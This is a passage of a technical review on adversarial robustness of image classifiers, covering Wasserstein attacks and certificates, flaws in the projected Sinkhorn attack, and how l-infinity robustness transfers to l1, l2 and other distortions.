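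The largest movement is never less than the average, so the worst loss under a limit on the average movement is at least as large as the adversarial risk. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) combines this fact with a Lipschitz bound. If the loss has l-infinity Lipschitz constant L and the average movement is at most ρ, the average loss rises by at most Lρ. An l-infinity Lipschitz bound therefore guarantees a form of Wasserstein robustness, but for shifts between datasets.

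A low worst-case loss does not guarantee high robust accuracy. Le and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy and similar training losses, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than one with almost none. The first classifier may be right by only a tiny margin everywhere, which keeps its average loss moderately high, while the second is very confident on unaltered images but fails on slightly altered ones.

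Standard adversarial training corresponds to a transport cost of zero inside the budget and infinity outside it. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) study softer costs that let an altered image leave the budget with a penalty. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the lowest achievable worst-case loss on a large training sample is, with high probability, close to the lowest achievable on the whole population.

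*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks that are penalized for distance instead of held to a fixed limit. It shows that when each image is attacked separately, two images can end up with a larger total penalty than if they had swapped destinations. Correcting such assignments gave stronger attacks during training and more robust networks in tests on CIFAR-10.

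## Do l-infinity-robust networks resist Wasserstein attacks?

An l-infinity certificate covers only very small Wasserstein changes, but a network with smooth gradients could withstand much larger ones. Wong and colleagues tested this in the 2019 paper that introduced the Wasserstein threat model. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained for l-infinity certificates, and it kept nearly all of its accuracy. That result now looks much less reliable because two other groups published far stronger Wasserstein attacks in 2020.

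### The original experiment

The experiment compared three CIFAR-10 networks. The first was a standard ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The second had the same design but was trained on Wasserstein adversarial examples. The third, from earlier work on certification, was trained to be provably robust to l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. The table gives their accuracy at a Wasserstein budget of 0.1, which lets the attacker move 10% of an image's intensity by one pixel.

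| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at radius 0.1 | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3% | 3% |
| Trained for l-infinity certificates | 66.3% | 61% | 92% |
| Trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 76% | 94% |

The l-infinity network lost about five points, roughly the same as the network trained on the attack. Its certificate can't explain this result, because a guarantee at 2/255 converts to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.000005, roughly 1/18,000 of the attack's budget.

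The result was weaker on MNIST. The l-infinity network was guaranteed robust to l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, which for a typical digit covers a Wasserstein radius of about 0.001. The attack began its search at a Wasserstein radius of 0.3. A standard network failed on half the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white, which stops many l-infinity attacks on MNIST, barely helped. The l-infinity network needed a substantially larger radius before it failed as often, but its accuracy eventually fell to 0%. Only the Wasserstein-trained network kept its accuracy above 0% at every radius tested.

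Levine and Feizi later included the l-infinity MNIST network in their own comparison, using the same attack. They didn't try to reproduce the CIFAR-10 result because no code was available for that network.

The l-infinity network's low clean accuracy can't explain much of the gap in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The network classifies only 66% of images correctly, and these may be the easy ones, which may also be harder to attack. But the standard network still classified only 3% of all test images correctly under attack. Even if all of those were among the easy 66%, it would have kept less than 5% of that easy set, while the l-infinity network kept 92% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

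The stronger objection is that the l-infinity network was smaller, with four residual blocks of 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters, and the experiment had no ordinarily trained network of the same size. Some of the difference between 61% and 3% may therefore come from the architecture, but the results don't show how much.

### The projected Sinkhorn attack

The attack is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l-infinity budget, the projection takes one clipping operation, but for a Wasserstein budget it requires a search over transport plans. Even when mass can move only within a colour channel, a full plan for a CIFAR-10 image has over three million entries, and the attack must compute a new plan at every step.

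Wong and colleagues made this affordable in two ways. They let intensity move only within a 5 by 5 window around each pixel, which leaves 25 possible destinations. They also replaced the exact projection with an approximate one. If w is the image after the gradient step and x is the original, their method looks for the image z and plan Π that solve

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi}\; \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij},$$

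where Π must turn x into z at a cost within the budget. The first term keeps z close to w. The second is an entropy term, which rewards plans that spread intensity widely. It has no meaning for the attacker and is there because it gives the solution a convenient form:

$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\, e^{\beta_j},$$

where C_ij is the distance from pixel i to pixel j. Instead of millions of entries, the algorithm now has to find one number α and one number β for each pixel, plus a single number ψ. It adjusts them in turn:

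1. It sets each α so that the pixel sends out exactly the intensity it had in the original image.
2. It sets each β so that what a pixel receives matches its value in the new image.
3. It adjusts ψ, which acts as a price on distance, to bring the total transport cost towards the budget.

The method is called "projected Sinkhorn" because its first two steps resemble the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard way of approximating Wasserstein distances by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. On CIFAR-10 the cycle converged after 30 to 40 rounds, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

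At test time the attack also increased its radius as it ran. On CIFAR-10 it started at a radius of 0.001 and periodically multiplied it by 1.17 until the network made a mistake or 400 iterations had passed. The accuracy at a radius of 0.1 is the share of images for which the attack had not caused a mistake by the time it reached that radius.

### Budget that the attack didn't spend

The weakness comes from the entropy term. An exponential is never zero, so under this formula every pixel sends some intensity to every other pixel within its window, whether or not that helps the attacker. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright and each sends half a unit to the other. The plan has a transport cost of 1, but the image hasn't changed. In smooth parts of a picture, most of the transport cancels like this, so the plan can use its full budget while the image stays much closer to the original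 than the budget allows.

Wu and colleagues tested projected Sinkhorn on two random 400-pixel images that were a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 apart. They first used it to project one image onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. A correct projection would land on the edge of the ball, at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn produced distances between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the weight of the entropy term. They then enlarged the ball to radius 1. The image was already inside it, so a correct projection would have left the image unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56.

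This second error particularly harms attacks that take small steps. After each step, the projection pulls the image back towards the original even when the attack hasn't used up its budget, so the attack makes almost no progress. Large steps partly avoid this but make the search unstable. Giving the entropy term less weight also helps, until the exponentials become too extreme for the computer to handle.

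The effect was just as large on the real digits of MNIST, where the original attack had a budget of 0.5 but produced images at an average distance of only 0.11. Hu and colleagues also found that the attack often used less than half of its budget.

The 2019 paper contains hints of this. Its appendix reports that a heavier entropy term blurs the image and makes adversarial examples harder to find, and that the attack found none at the heaviest settings. The size of the transport window also affected the results for the l-infinity network on MNIST. With a 3 by 3 window, the attack only reduced that network's accuracy to 41% at a radius of 1.83, although it reduced the standard network's to 2.8%. Larger windows were much more effective against the l-infinity network, so testing it with only the 3 by 3 window would have made it look far more robust than it was.

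### Better steps

Hu and colleagues kept the Sinkhorn approach but changed the gradient step. The original attack changed every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. That is the best step under an l-infinity limit, which lets every pixel change by the full amount at once. Under a Wasserstein limit, every unit of intensity moved counts toward the total, so the attacker does best to move intensity where the gradient differs most between nearby pixels. Using only the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, which is needed to find those pixels, and treats a pixel that hardly matters like one that matters a great deal.

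They replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, rescaled, and took much larger steps. They also limited pixel values in the projection so that no pixel could become brighter than white. This removed the need for clipping, which can push an image outside its Wasserstein budget. On a standard MNIST network, the average radius needed to cause a mistake fell from 0.443 to 0.135.

They then attacked the Wasserstein-trained networks from the 2019 paper. They list each radius multiplied by the number of pixels in the image, so a listed value of 100 is a radius of about 0.13 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.1 if each position in the image counts as one pixel, or 0.03 if each colour value does. The table shows accuracy at a listed value of 100 as they made the two changes to the step.

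| Attack on the Wasserstein-trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 82% |
| With larger steps | 88% | 55% |
| With larger steps and the full gradient | 39% | 20% |

At this radius, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the original attack was 82%, the same as its clean accuracy. The new attack reduced its correct answers by three-quarters. At ten times the radius, accuracy was 77% under the original attack and 0% under the new one.

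The original attack's poor choice of step could have exaggerated the l-infinity network's robustness more than that of the others. The attack started with sign-based changes, the kind that l-infinity training guards against, and then fitted them into a Wasserstein budget. This is a guess, because Hu and colleagues didn't run their attack on the l-infinity network.

### Exact projection

Wu and colleagues got rid of the approximation. They let the attack search over transport plans directly, and obtained the altered image by adding up what each pixel receives:

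$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0}\; \text{loss}\big(\Pi^\top \mathbf 1,\, y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1 = x \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le \delta .$$

The first condition makes each pixel send out exactly what it had, and the second limits the total transport cost to δ. After a gradient step, the plan usually breaks both conditions. The attack finds the nearest valid plan by putting a price on distance:

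1. It subtracts the price times the distance from every entry of the plan.
2. It then corrects each row separately, so that the entries are non-negative and add up to the pixel's original intensity. A fast, exact method for this already existed.
3. If the resulting plan costs more than δ, it raises the price, and otherwise it lowers it.

Each trial halves the range in which the right penalty can lie, and about 15 trials were enough. Without an entropy term, a pixel can keep all of its intensity, so the attack uses none of its allowed perturbation on exchanges between pixels that cancel out. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round of the attack took between a seventh and a fifth as long as a round of projected Sinkhorn.

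Some of the altered images contained pixels brighter than white, so a final correction brought them back into range without exceeding the budget. The results below include this correction, although it weakened the attack. The earlier attack had no such correction, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still did much worse.

The table compares the attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2019 paper and on a third that Wu and colleagues trained with a fast variant of their own attack. "Tuned" means projected Sinkhorn with the entropy weight that worked best without numerical failure.

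| Network | Attack | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original settings | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Standard | Tuned | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| Standard | Exact projection | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Trained on the original attack | Tuned | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Trained on the original attack | Exact projection | 72.5% | 56.3% | 42.2% |
| Trained on the stronger attack | Exact projection | 76.8% | 67.0% | 56.8% |

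A radius of 0.005 seemed almost harmless with the original attack settings, but an attack with exact projection fools a standard network on nearly every image at that radius. In a test of only 100 ImageNet images, a standard network's accuracy was 38% under the tuned attack and 7% under the attack with exact projection.

On MNIST, the Wasserstein-trained network scored 86.5% under the original attack at a radius of 0.5, more than twice the standard network's 40.1%. Under exact projection at a radius of only 0.1, it scored 1.1%, while the standard network scored 63.4%. Training on the weak attack had made the network far more vulnerable to exact projection than no adversarial training. The network had apparently learned to stop the original attack's search procedure without becoming robust to the changes that the budget allows.

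The attack by Wu and colleagues seems to be the stronger of the two new attacks. The appliedAI institute compared them on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using the fast variant. Wu's attack fooled the network more often than the attack by Hu and colleagues, but took 902 seconds per batch instead of 329. The institute ran both with default settings and describes the comparison as a quick one.

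### What remains of the 61%

The 61% figure comes from a single attack, so it is only an upper bound on the l-infinity network's accuracy at a radius of 0.1. The true accuracy now looks much lower, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested an l-infinity-robust network with their stronger attacks, and the later work on Wasserstein certificates described below didn't either.

Results for the other networks suggest roughly how far the l-infinity network's accuracy might fall under exact projection. The original attack needed a radius of 0.1 to bring the standard network down to 3%, while exact projection brought it to 3.4% at 0.005. If the l-infinity network followed the same pattern, its accuracy would be about 61% at 0.005. The difference between the attacks was much larger for the Wasserstein-trained network, which kept 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1 under the original attack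 but fell below 73% at 0.001 under exact projection. On that pattern, the l-infinity network could drop to 61% before the radius reached 0.001.

The first pattern seems more likely. The Wasserstein-trained network was trained against the weak attack, so it could adapt to that attack's quirks. The l-infinity network wasn't trained against it, so its score shouldn't be inflated in the same way. If so, at a radius of 0.005 it would be far more robust than the standard network, which has almost no accuracy left at that radius. But this is an extrapolation from two other networks, and the l-infinity network was smaller than both.

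A weak attack can misrank networks as well as misstate their individual scores, even when all of them face the same attack. Under exact projection, the ranking of the standard and Wasserstein-trained networks reversed on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the Wasserstein-trained network stayed well ahead. The clearest case of misranking, however, involves a network that had been trained against the weak attack.

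In theory, some robustness should also carry over, because l-infinity training tends to shrink the gradient's l1 norm, which limits sensitivity to moved intensity. How much this helps depends on how the gradient is arranged across the image, which none of these experiments measured.

Hu and colleagues found a Wasserstein perturbation that made an l2-robust ImageNet classifier mislabel a photograph. They give no success rate, and a single image proves only that l2 robustness doesn't rule out such failures. Such failures are expected because an l2 certificate covers only small Wasserstein changes. The example also doesn't settle whether l-infinity-robust networks resist Wasserstein attacks, since l2 and l-infinity training penalise different properties of the gradient.

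A fairly simple direct test would be to run a Wasserstein attack with exact projection, at radii between 0.001 and 0.005, on an l-infinity-robust network and an ordinary network of the same architecture. A recent robust network would be more informative than the one from 2019, which misclassified a third of unaltered images and was trained for a budget of only 2/255. The leading networks on the l-infinity leaderboard keep about 75% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the 2019 result is weak evidence of how accurate they would be against attacks that move intensity between pixels.

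### Shifts, rotations and blur

The Wasserstein distance was attractive partly because it stays small when a picture shifts or turns slightly. If robustness in this distance works as its proponents hoped, a Wasserstein-trained network should handle such changes better than a standard one. Hu and colleagues tested this with networks trained on their own stronger attack. These networks were more robust than the earlier ones, scoring 52% on CIFAR-10 at the listed radius, where the old network had scored 20%.

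The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. It gives shifts as a share of the image's width and blur as the width of the blurring filter in pixels.

| Change | Average Wasserstein distance | Standard network | Wasserstein-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift of 5% | 1.0 | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift of 20% | 3.7 | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation of 5 degrees | 0.8 | 91.6% | 82.8% |
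| Rotation of 20 degrees | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 1.6 | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 2.2 | 15.4% | 24.7% |

The trained network beat the standard one by a large margin only on blur, which the researchers count as the one case where the training worked. It was also 6.5 points ahead on the largest rotation, but behind on smaller rotations and all shifts, largely because it had started ten points lower. On MNIST, it did worse than the standard network on every rotation and blur, and was ahead only on the largest shift, by one point.

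The shifts barely lowered the standard network's accuracy, so robust training could not have added much there. The lightest blur lowered it by 60 points, compared with 0.3 for the smallest shift, even though the blur has a smaller Wasserstein distance. The distance is evidently a poor guide to which everyday changes will lower a network's accuracy.

Blur may have been the exception because, like an attack confined to a small window, it spreads each pixel's intensity over its immediate neighbours. A 5 by 5 window allows moves of at most two pixels in each direction, whereas a 20% shift moves everything in a CIFAR-10 image by more than six pixels. Shifts and rotations also move the whole image in a coordinated way, while an attacker can send intensity from each pixel in different directions.

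As remedies, Hu and colleagues suggest training with larger radii once defences are good enough, or restricting the threat model to smooth movements, in which neighbouring pixels move together. They sketch a limit on how much the movements within a transport plan may vary, but it makes the optimisation non-convex, so existing algorithms can't easily handle it. They also note that for a known change such as rotation, adding rotated images to the training data works well.

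### Certificates for moved intensity

Stronger attacks can only lower the upper bound on a network's accuracy. Establishing a lower bound requires a certificate, which Wong and colleagues tried to get by adapting the method they had used to produce their l-infinity network.

The method has to find the worst input for a linear function within the budget. This step was easy to adapt, because a simplified version of the projected Sinkhorn algorithm can do it for a Wasserstein budget. But the method also has to determine whether the input to each ReLU in the network could be positive, negative or either. It does this by passing a separate range for every pixel through the layers, as interval bound propagation does.

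For a Wasserstein budget, these ranges soon become uninformative because the attacker can completely empty or fill any single pixel. On a typical CIFAR-10 image, this becomes possible at a radius of roughly 0.0007, and from that radius up the method has to allow for every possible image.

Flow-based certificates avoid the problem because they turn the budget into a limit on the l1 norm of the flows instead of a range for each pixel. For example, a first-layer unit might have a checkerboard of weights, +0.01 and −0.01, over all 3,072 values. If every value can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the unit's input can vary over a range of 30.7. But moving one unit of intensity to a neighbouring pixel changes that input by only 0.02, so the transport budget of 7.25 at a radius of 0.005 can change it by at most 0.145 in either direction. This range is about a hundred times narrower, so many more ReLUs will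 have a known state.

Wegel and colleagues tested their version on 100 MNIST images. It describes each image as a flow from a fixed reference image. The choice of reference made little difference to the certified radius on average, but a large difference for individual images. Since every certificate is a valid lower bound, they could try six references and keep the largest radius. Their method scales poorly with network depth, so the result doesn't extend to a network like ResNet-18.

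Smoothing doesn't have this limitation, because it treats the network as a black box. Levine and Feizi add the noise to the flows, and their CIFAR-10 results show how the amount of noise affects the guarantee. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
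|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 | 0.000203 |
| 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 | 0.000406 |
| 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 | 0.00101 |
| 0.001 | 61.7% | 0.000127 | 0.00203 |

The last column follows from the number of votes. They used 10,000 noisy copies, and even if all the votes agree, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the true vote share is at least 99.97%. Their formula therefore gives a radius of at most 2.03 times the noise. With the least noise, the median image reaches this ceiling, so at least half of the images had a unanimous vote for the correct label. More noise raises the ceiling, but the votes agree less and the certified radius eventually falls. Ten times as many votes would raise the ceiling by only about 28%.

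The best median radius, 0.000223, guarantees that moving about a third of one value's full brightness to the next pixel won't change the label of a typical image.

They also ran the original Wasserstein attack on their smoothed networks. On MNIST, the smoothed network was more robust than the l-infinity network at every radius, but less robust than the Wasserstein-trained network at large radii. The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. They concluded that both certificates and attacks needed to improve. Attacks improved in 2020, and one that uses exact projection fools a standard CIFAR-10 network on about 70% of images at a radius of 0.001, which is less than five times the best median radius that smoothing can certify.

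## Does l-infinity robustness carry over to other norms and unforeseen distortions?

Training against l-infinity attacks teaches a network to resist faint changes spread over the whole image. With the common l1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can instead take a dozen colour values from 0 to full brightness. That change has an l2 size of about 3.5, seven times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Since 2017, l1 attacks have produced some of the worst results for l-infinity training.

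### An l1 attack on the MNIST challenge

Mądry and colleagues published their robust MNIST network as a challenge and limited entrants to l-infinity changes of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their elastic-net attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

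where f measures how far the network still is from making a mistake. The l1 term pushes most entries of δ to zero, so the attack makes large changes to a few pixels. They built their adversarial examples against three ordinary networks and counted how many transferred to the robust one. A "confidence" setting controls how far the attack pushes past the point where the ordinary networks fail.

| Attack | Success rate | Average l1 size | Average l2 size | Average l-infinity size |
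|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

Sharma and Chen printed elastic-net digits that look much cleaner than PGD digits changed by the same l-infinity amount, and concluded that l-infinity should not be the only measure of visible distortion. The printed examples come from the setting with 39.9% success, and nobody tested how people saw them. Goodfellow's measurements offer a rough check, since the closest MNIST digits with different labels were 19.9 apart in l1 and 2.83 in l2. The average change at confidence 10 is just under both figures, but at confidence 30 it is well over both, so some of those changes may have altered the digit itself.

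The attack is consistent with the original robustness result, which covered changes of up to 0.3. Training against larger changes can't fix the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with changes of 0.4 or more, its accuracy fell to about 11%, roughly what guessing would give. At 0.5 or more, this is unavoidable because the attacker can turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey.

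### A problem where robustness in one norm rules out the other

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that a single network can't resist both kinds of attack on a simple artificial problem. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

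With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them averages 200 or −200, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An l-infinity attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, but can't reverse the sign of x₀. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the sign of x₀, but can change the sum by at most 2.

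A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore resists the l-infinity attacker, and one that uses only the sum resists the l1 attacker. The proof shows that no cleverer combination resists both. Suppose an input has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. It could be a +1 example after the l-infinity attack or a −1 example after the l1 attack. The two cases have identical distributions, so any answer is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true of the opposite mixture. Hence

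$$\Pr[\text{correct under the } \ell_\infty \text{ attack}] + \Pr[\text{correct under the } \ell_1 \text{ attack}] = 1 ,$$

and the average accuracy is 50%, the same as for a classifier that always answers +1.

They proved a similar result for small rotations and translations. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the noisy weak ones. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

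Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images. A photograph may contain many features that neither attacker can erase within the usual budgets, and the theorem does not cover whether networks can learn to use them.

### Training on several attacks at once

"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" trains networks on several attacks together. In its "max" strategy, the network trains on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image. The paper also introduces a better l1 attack, because the standard l1 step changes only one value at a time. The new attack changes all the values with the steepest gradients, typically between the top 0.5% and the top 20%.

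The table gives their MNIST results. The last column is the share of images that survived every attack, often called union accuracy.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity, 0.3 | l1, 10 | l2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
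| All three ("max") | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

L-infinity training gave no protection against l1 attacks. Joint training reached 52.4%, while a network that combined the best single-attack results without conflict could have reached 71.8%.

Part of that gap comes from gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead attacks although the network isn't robust. The l-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy against l2 PGD but only 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions. The full version of the paper traces this to a few filters in the first layer that compute roughly a constant times ReLU(x − 0.3), so they output zero for any pixel darker than 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise them past that threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can, but the gradient of these filters is zero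 at a black pixel, which gives PGD no information about which pixels to raise.

The jointly trained networks learned the same filters. They lowered their training loss against l1 and l2 attacks partly by masking the gradient, so the 52% reflects a weakness of the training method as well as any real conflict between the norms.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. A network trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 16.4% against l1 attacks with a budget of 7.8, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Robustness carried over much better from l1 to l-infinity. A network trained against l1 attacks kept 66.2% accuracy against l1 attacks and 53.4% against l-infinity attacks. Joint training reached 61.1% against both, about five points below what would be possible without a conflict.

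L-infinity training barely helped against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 8.9%, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary one. Training on both l-infinity attacks and these rotations and shifts raised the score against the worse of the two to 65.7%.

Even that network's accuracy fell to 56.0% when an attacker combined a smaller rotation with a weaker l-infinity perturbation. Mixing l1 and l-infinity perturbations lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference. A linear classifier that withstands two norm budgets also withstands any weighted mixture of them, and networks behave almost linearly over short distances. The result doesn't extend to rotations, which move pixel values around instead of adding to them.

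### A single attack for three norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that much of the loss came from running the attacks separately. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds one perturbation step by step:

1. From the current perturbation, it takes one l-infinity step, one l2 step and one l1 step, which gives three candidates.
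2. It projects each candidate back into the budget for its own norm.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts again from there.

The attack can switch norms as it runs, which separate attacks can't do. On MNIST, training with it gave a union accuracy of 58.4%, against 42.1% for the best simpler method in the same tests. It was also easier to tune: about 40% of its training runs exceeded 50% accuracy against a reduced set of attacks, while only 10% of runs with the "max" strategy exceeded 40%.

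The improvement was also clear on CIFAR-10.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity, 0.03 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three separate attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

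Compared with l-infinity training, multi steepest descent lowered accuracy under l-infinity attacks by less than three points and raised accuracy under l1 attacks by 37 points. For these photographs and perturbation budgets, the trade-off is evidently less severe than the one in the theorem.

L-infinity training also gave nearly as much l2 robustness here as l2 training did, although on MNIST it gave almost none. The size of the l2 budget probably doesn't explain the MNIST result, since by the equal-volume rule it corresponds to an l-infinity budget of about 0.15, half of what the network trained on. More likely, thresholds work well for black-and-white digits, and a network that can rely on them has less need to learn anything that would help in other norms.

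Robustness from l1 training depends heavily on the attack used in training. Maini and colleagues' l1-trained CIFAR-10 network had only 7.9% accuracy against l1 attacks and 0.2% against l-infinity attacks, far below the l1-trained network of Tramèr and Boneh. Maini and colleagues' larger l1 budget, 12 instead of 7.8, may explain part of the gap, but they also found that their network resisted mainly the gradient-based attack it had trained on.

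### What l1 and l-infinity robustness imply together

Robustness in both l1 and l-infinity also protects against the norms in between. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, worked out how much protection this gives. Suppose no l1 change of up to 12 and no l-infinity change of up to 8/255 alters a network's label for a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation has to exceed both limits to do any harm. The smallest such perturbation in l2 moves one value by just over 8/255 and spreads the rest of the l1 total evenly over the other 3,071 values. Its l2 size is

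$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \;\approx\; 0.22 .$$

The l-infinity guarantee alone covers an l2 radius of 0.031. Adding the l1 guarantee makes that radius about seven times larger, which is still below the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

Linear classifiers do better. If w is the vector of weights and m the margin, the safe radius in each norm is m divided by the dual norm of w:

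$$r_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_1 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2} .$$

The squared l2 norm of w is at most its largest absolute entry times the sum of its absolute entries, so

$$r_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{r_1\, r_\infty} .$$

At the same budgets this is about 0.61 (the later paper lists 0.6178), which covers the usual l2 budget. A linear classifier also withstands mixtures of l1 and l-infinity changes, which provides the extra protection.

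ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so this gives a reason to expect l2 robustness in them but doesn't guarantee it. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, relied on it to leave out l2 attacks and train only on the two extreme norms, l1 and l-infinity. Their method can also take a network that is already robust in one norm and make it robust in several, which took three passes through the training data on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. An l-infinity-trained network thus seems to be a useful starting point for robustness in other norms, even when it isn't already robust in them.

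### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recently, *Auto-ART* tested ten leaderboard networks and found the same weakness. Their average score was 12.3 points lower when robustness was averaged over several norms instead of measured under l-infinity alone, and l1 attacks consistently did the most damage to the l-infinity-trained networks.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes two attacks outside the l-p norms, one that recolours the image and another, StAdv, that warps it slightly.

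| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Recolouring | Warping | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 85.9% | 51.4% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| l-infinity with regularisation | 83.2% | 51.5% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 34.8% | 29.9% |
| l-infinity and warping together | 82.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 53.7% | 39.8% |
| l-infinity first, then fine-tuning on both | 82.0% | 44.3% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 57.8% | 41.3% |

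Robustness from l-infinity training carried over well to l2 attacks and recolouring but poorly to warping. The regularisation more than doubled accuracy against warping without training the network on warped images and without reducing l-infinity accuracy. Fine-tuning gave a slightly better result than training on both attacks from the start, and the fine-tuning step took less than half as long.

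Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image among several expert networks, reaches 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Multi steepest descent, an older method, scores only three to four percentage points lower in the same tests, at 15.2% and 35.8%.

Union scores from different papers are hard to compare because each score depends on three budgets. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. Both sets use an l1 budget of 12. The first adds budgets of 2/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, and the second adds 8/255 in l-infinity and 1.5 in l2. A network could do well on the first set and badly on the second.

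### Five kinds of attack at many sizes

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether robustness to one type of attack carries over to others, using 100 ImageNet classes. They used l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, an elastic attack that warps the image, and a JPEG attack that limits the change to each frequency component instead of each pixel. Each type came in six or seven sizes, making 32 attacks in total. They trained networks against each type at a range of sizes and tested them against all 32 attacks.

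| Training | Higher accuracy against | Lower accuracy against |
|---|---|---|
| l2 instead of l-infinity | l2, l1, JPEG, elastic | l-infinity (slightly) |
| Elastic, at large sizes | Elastic, at large sizes | l-infinity, l2, l1, JPEG |

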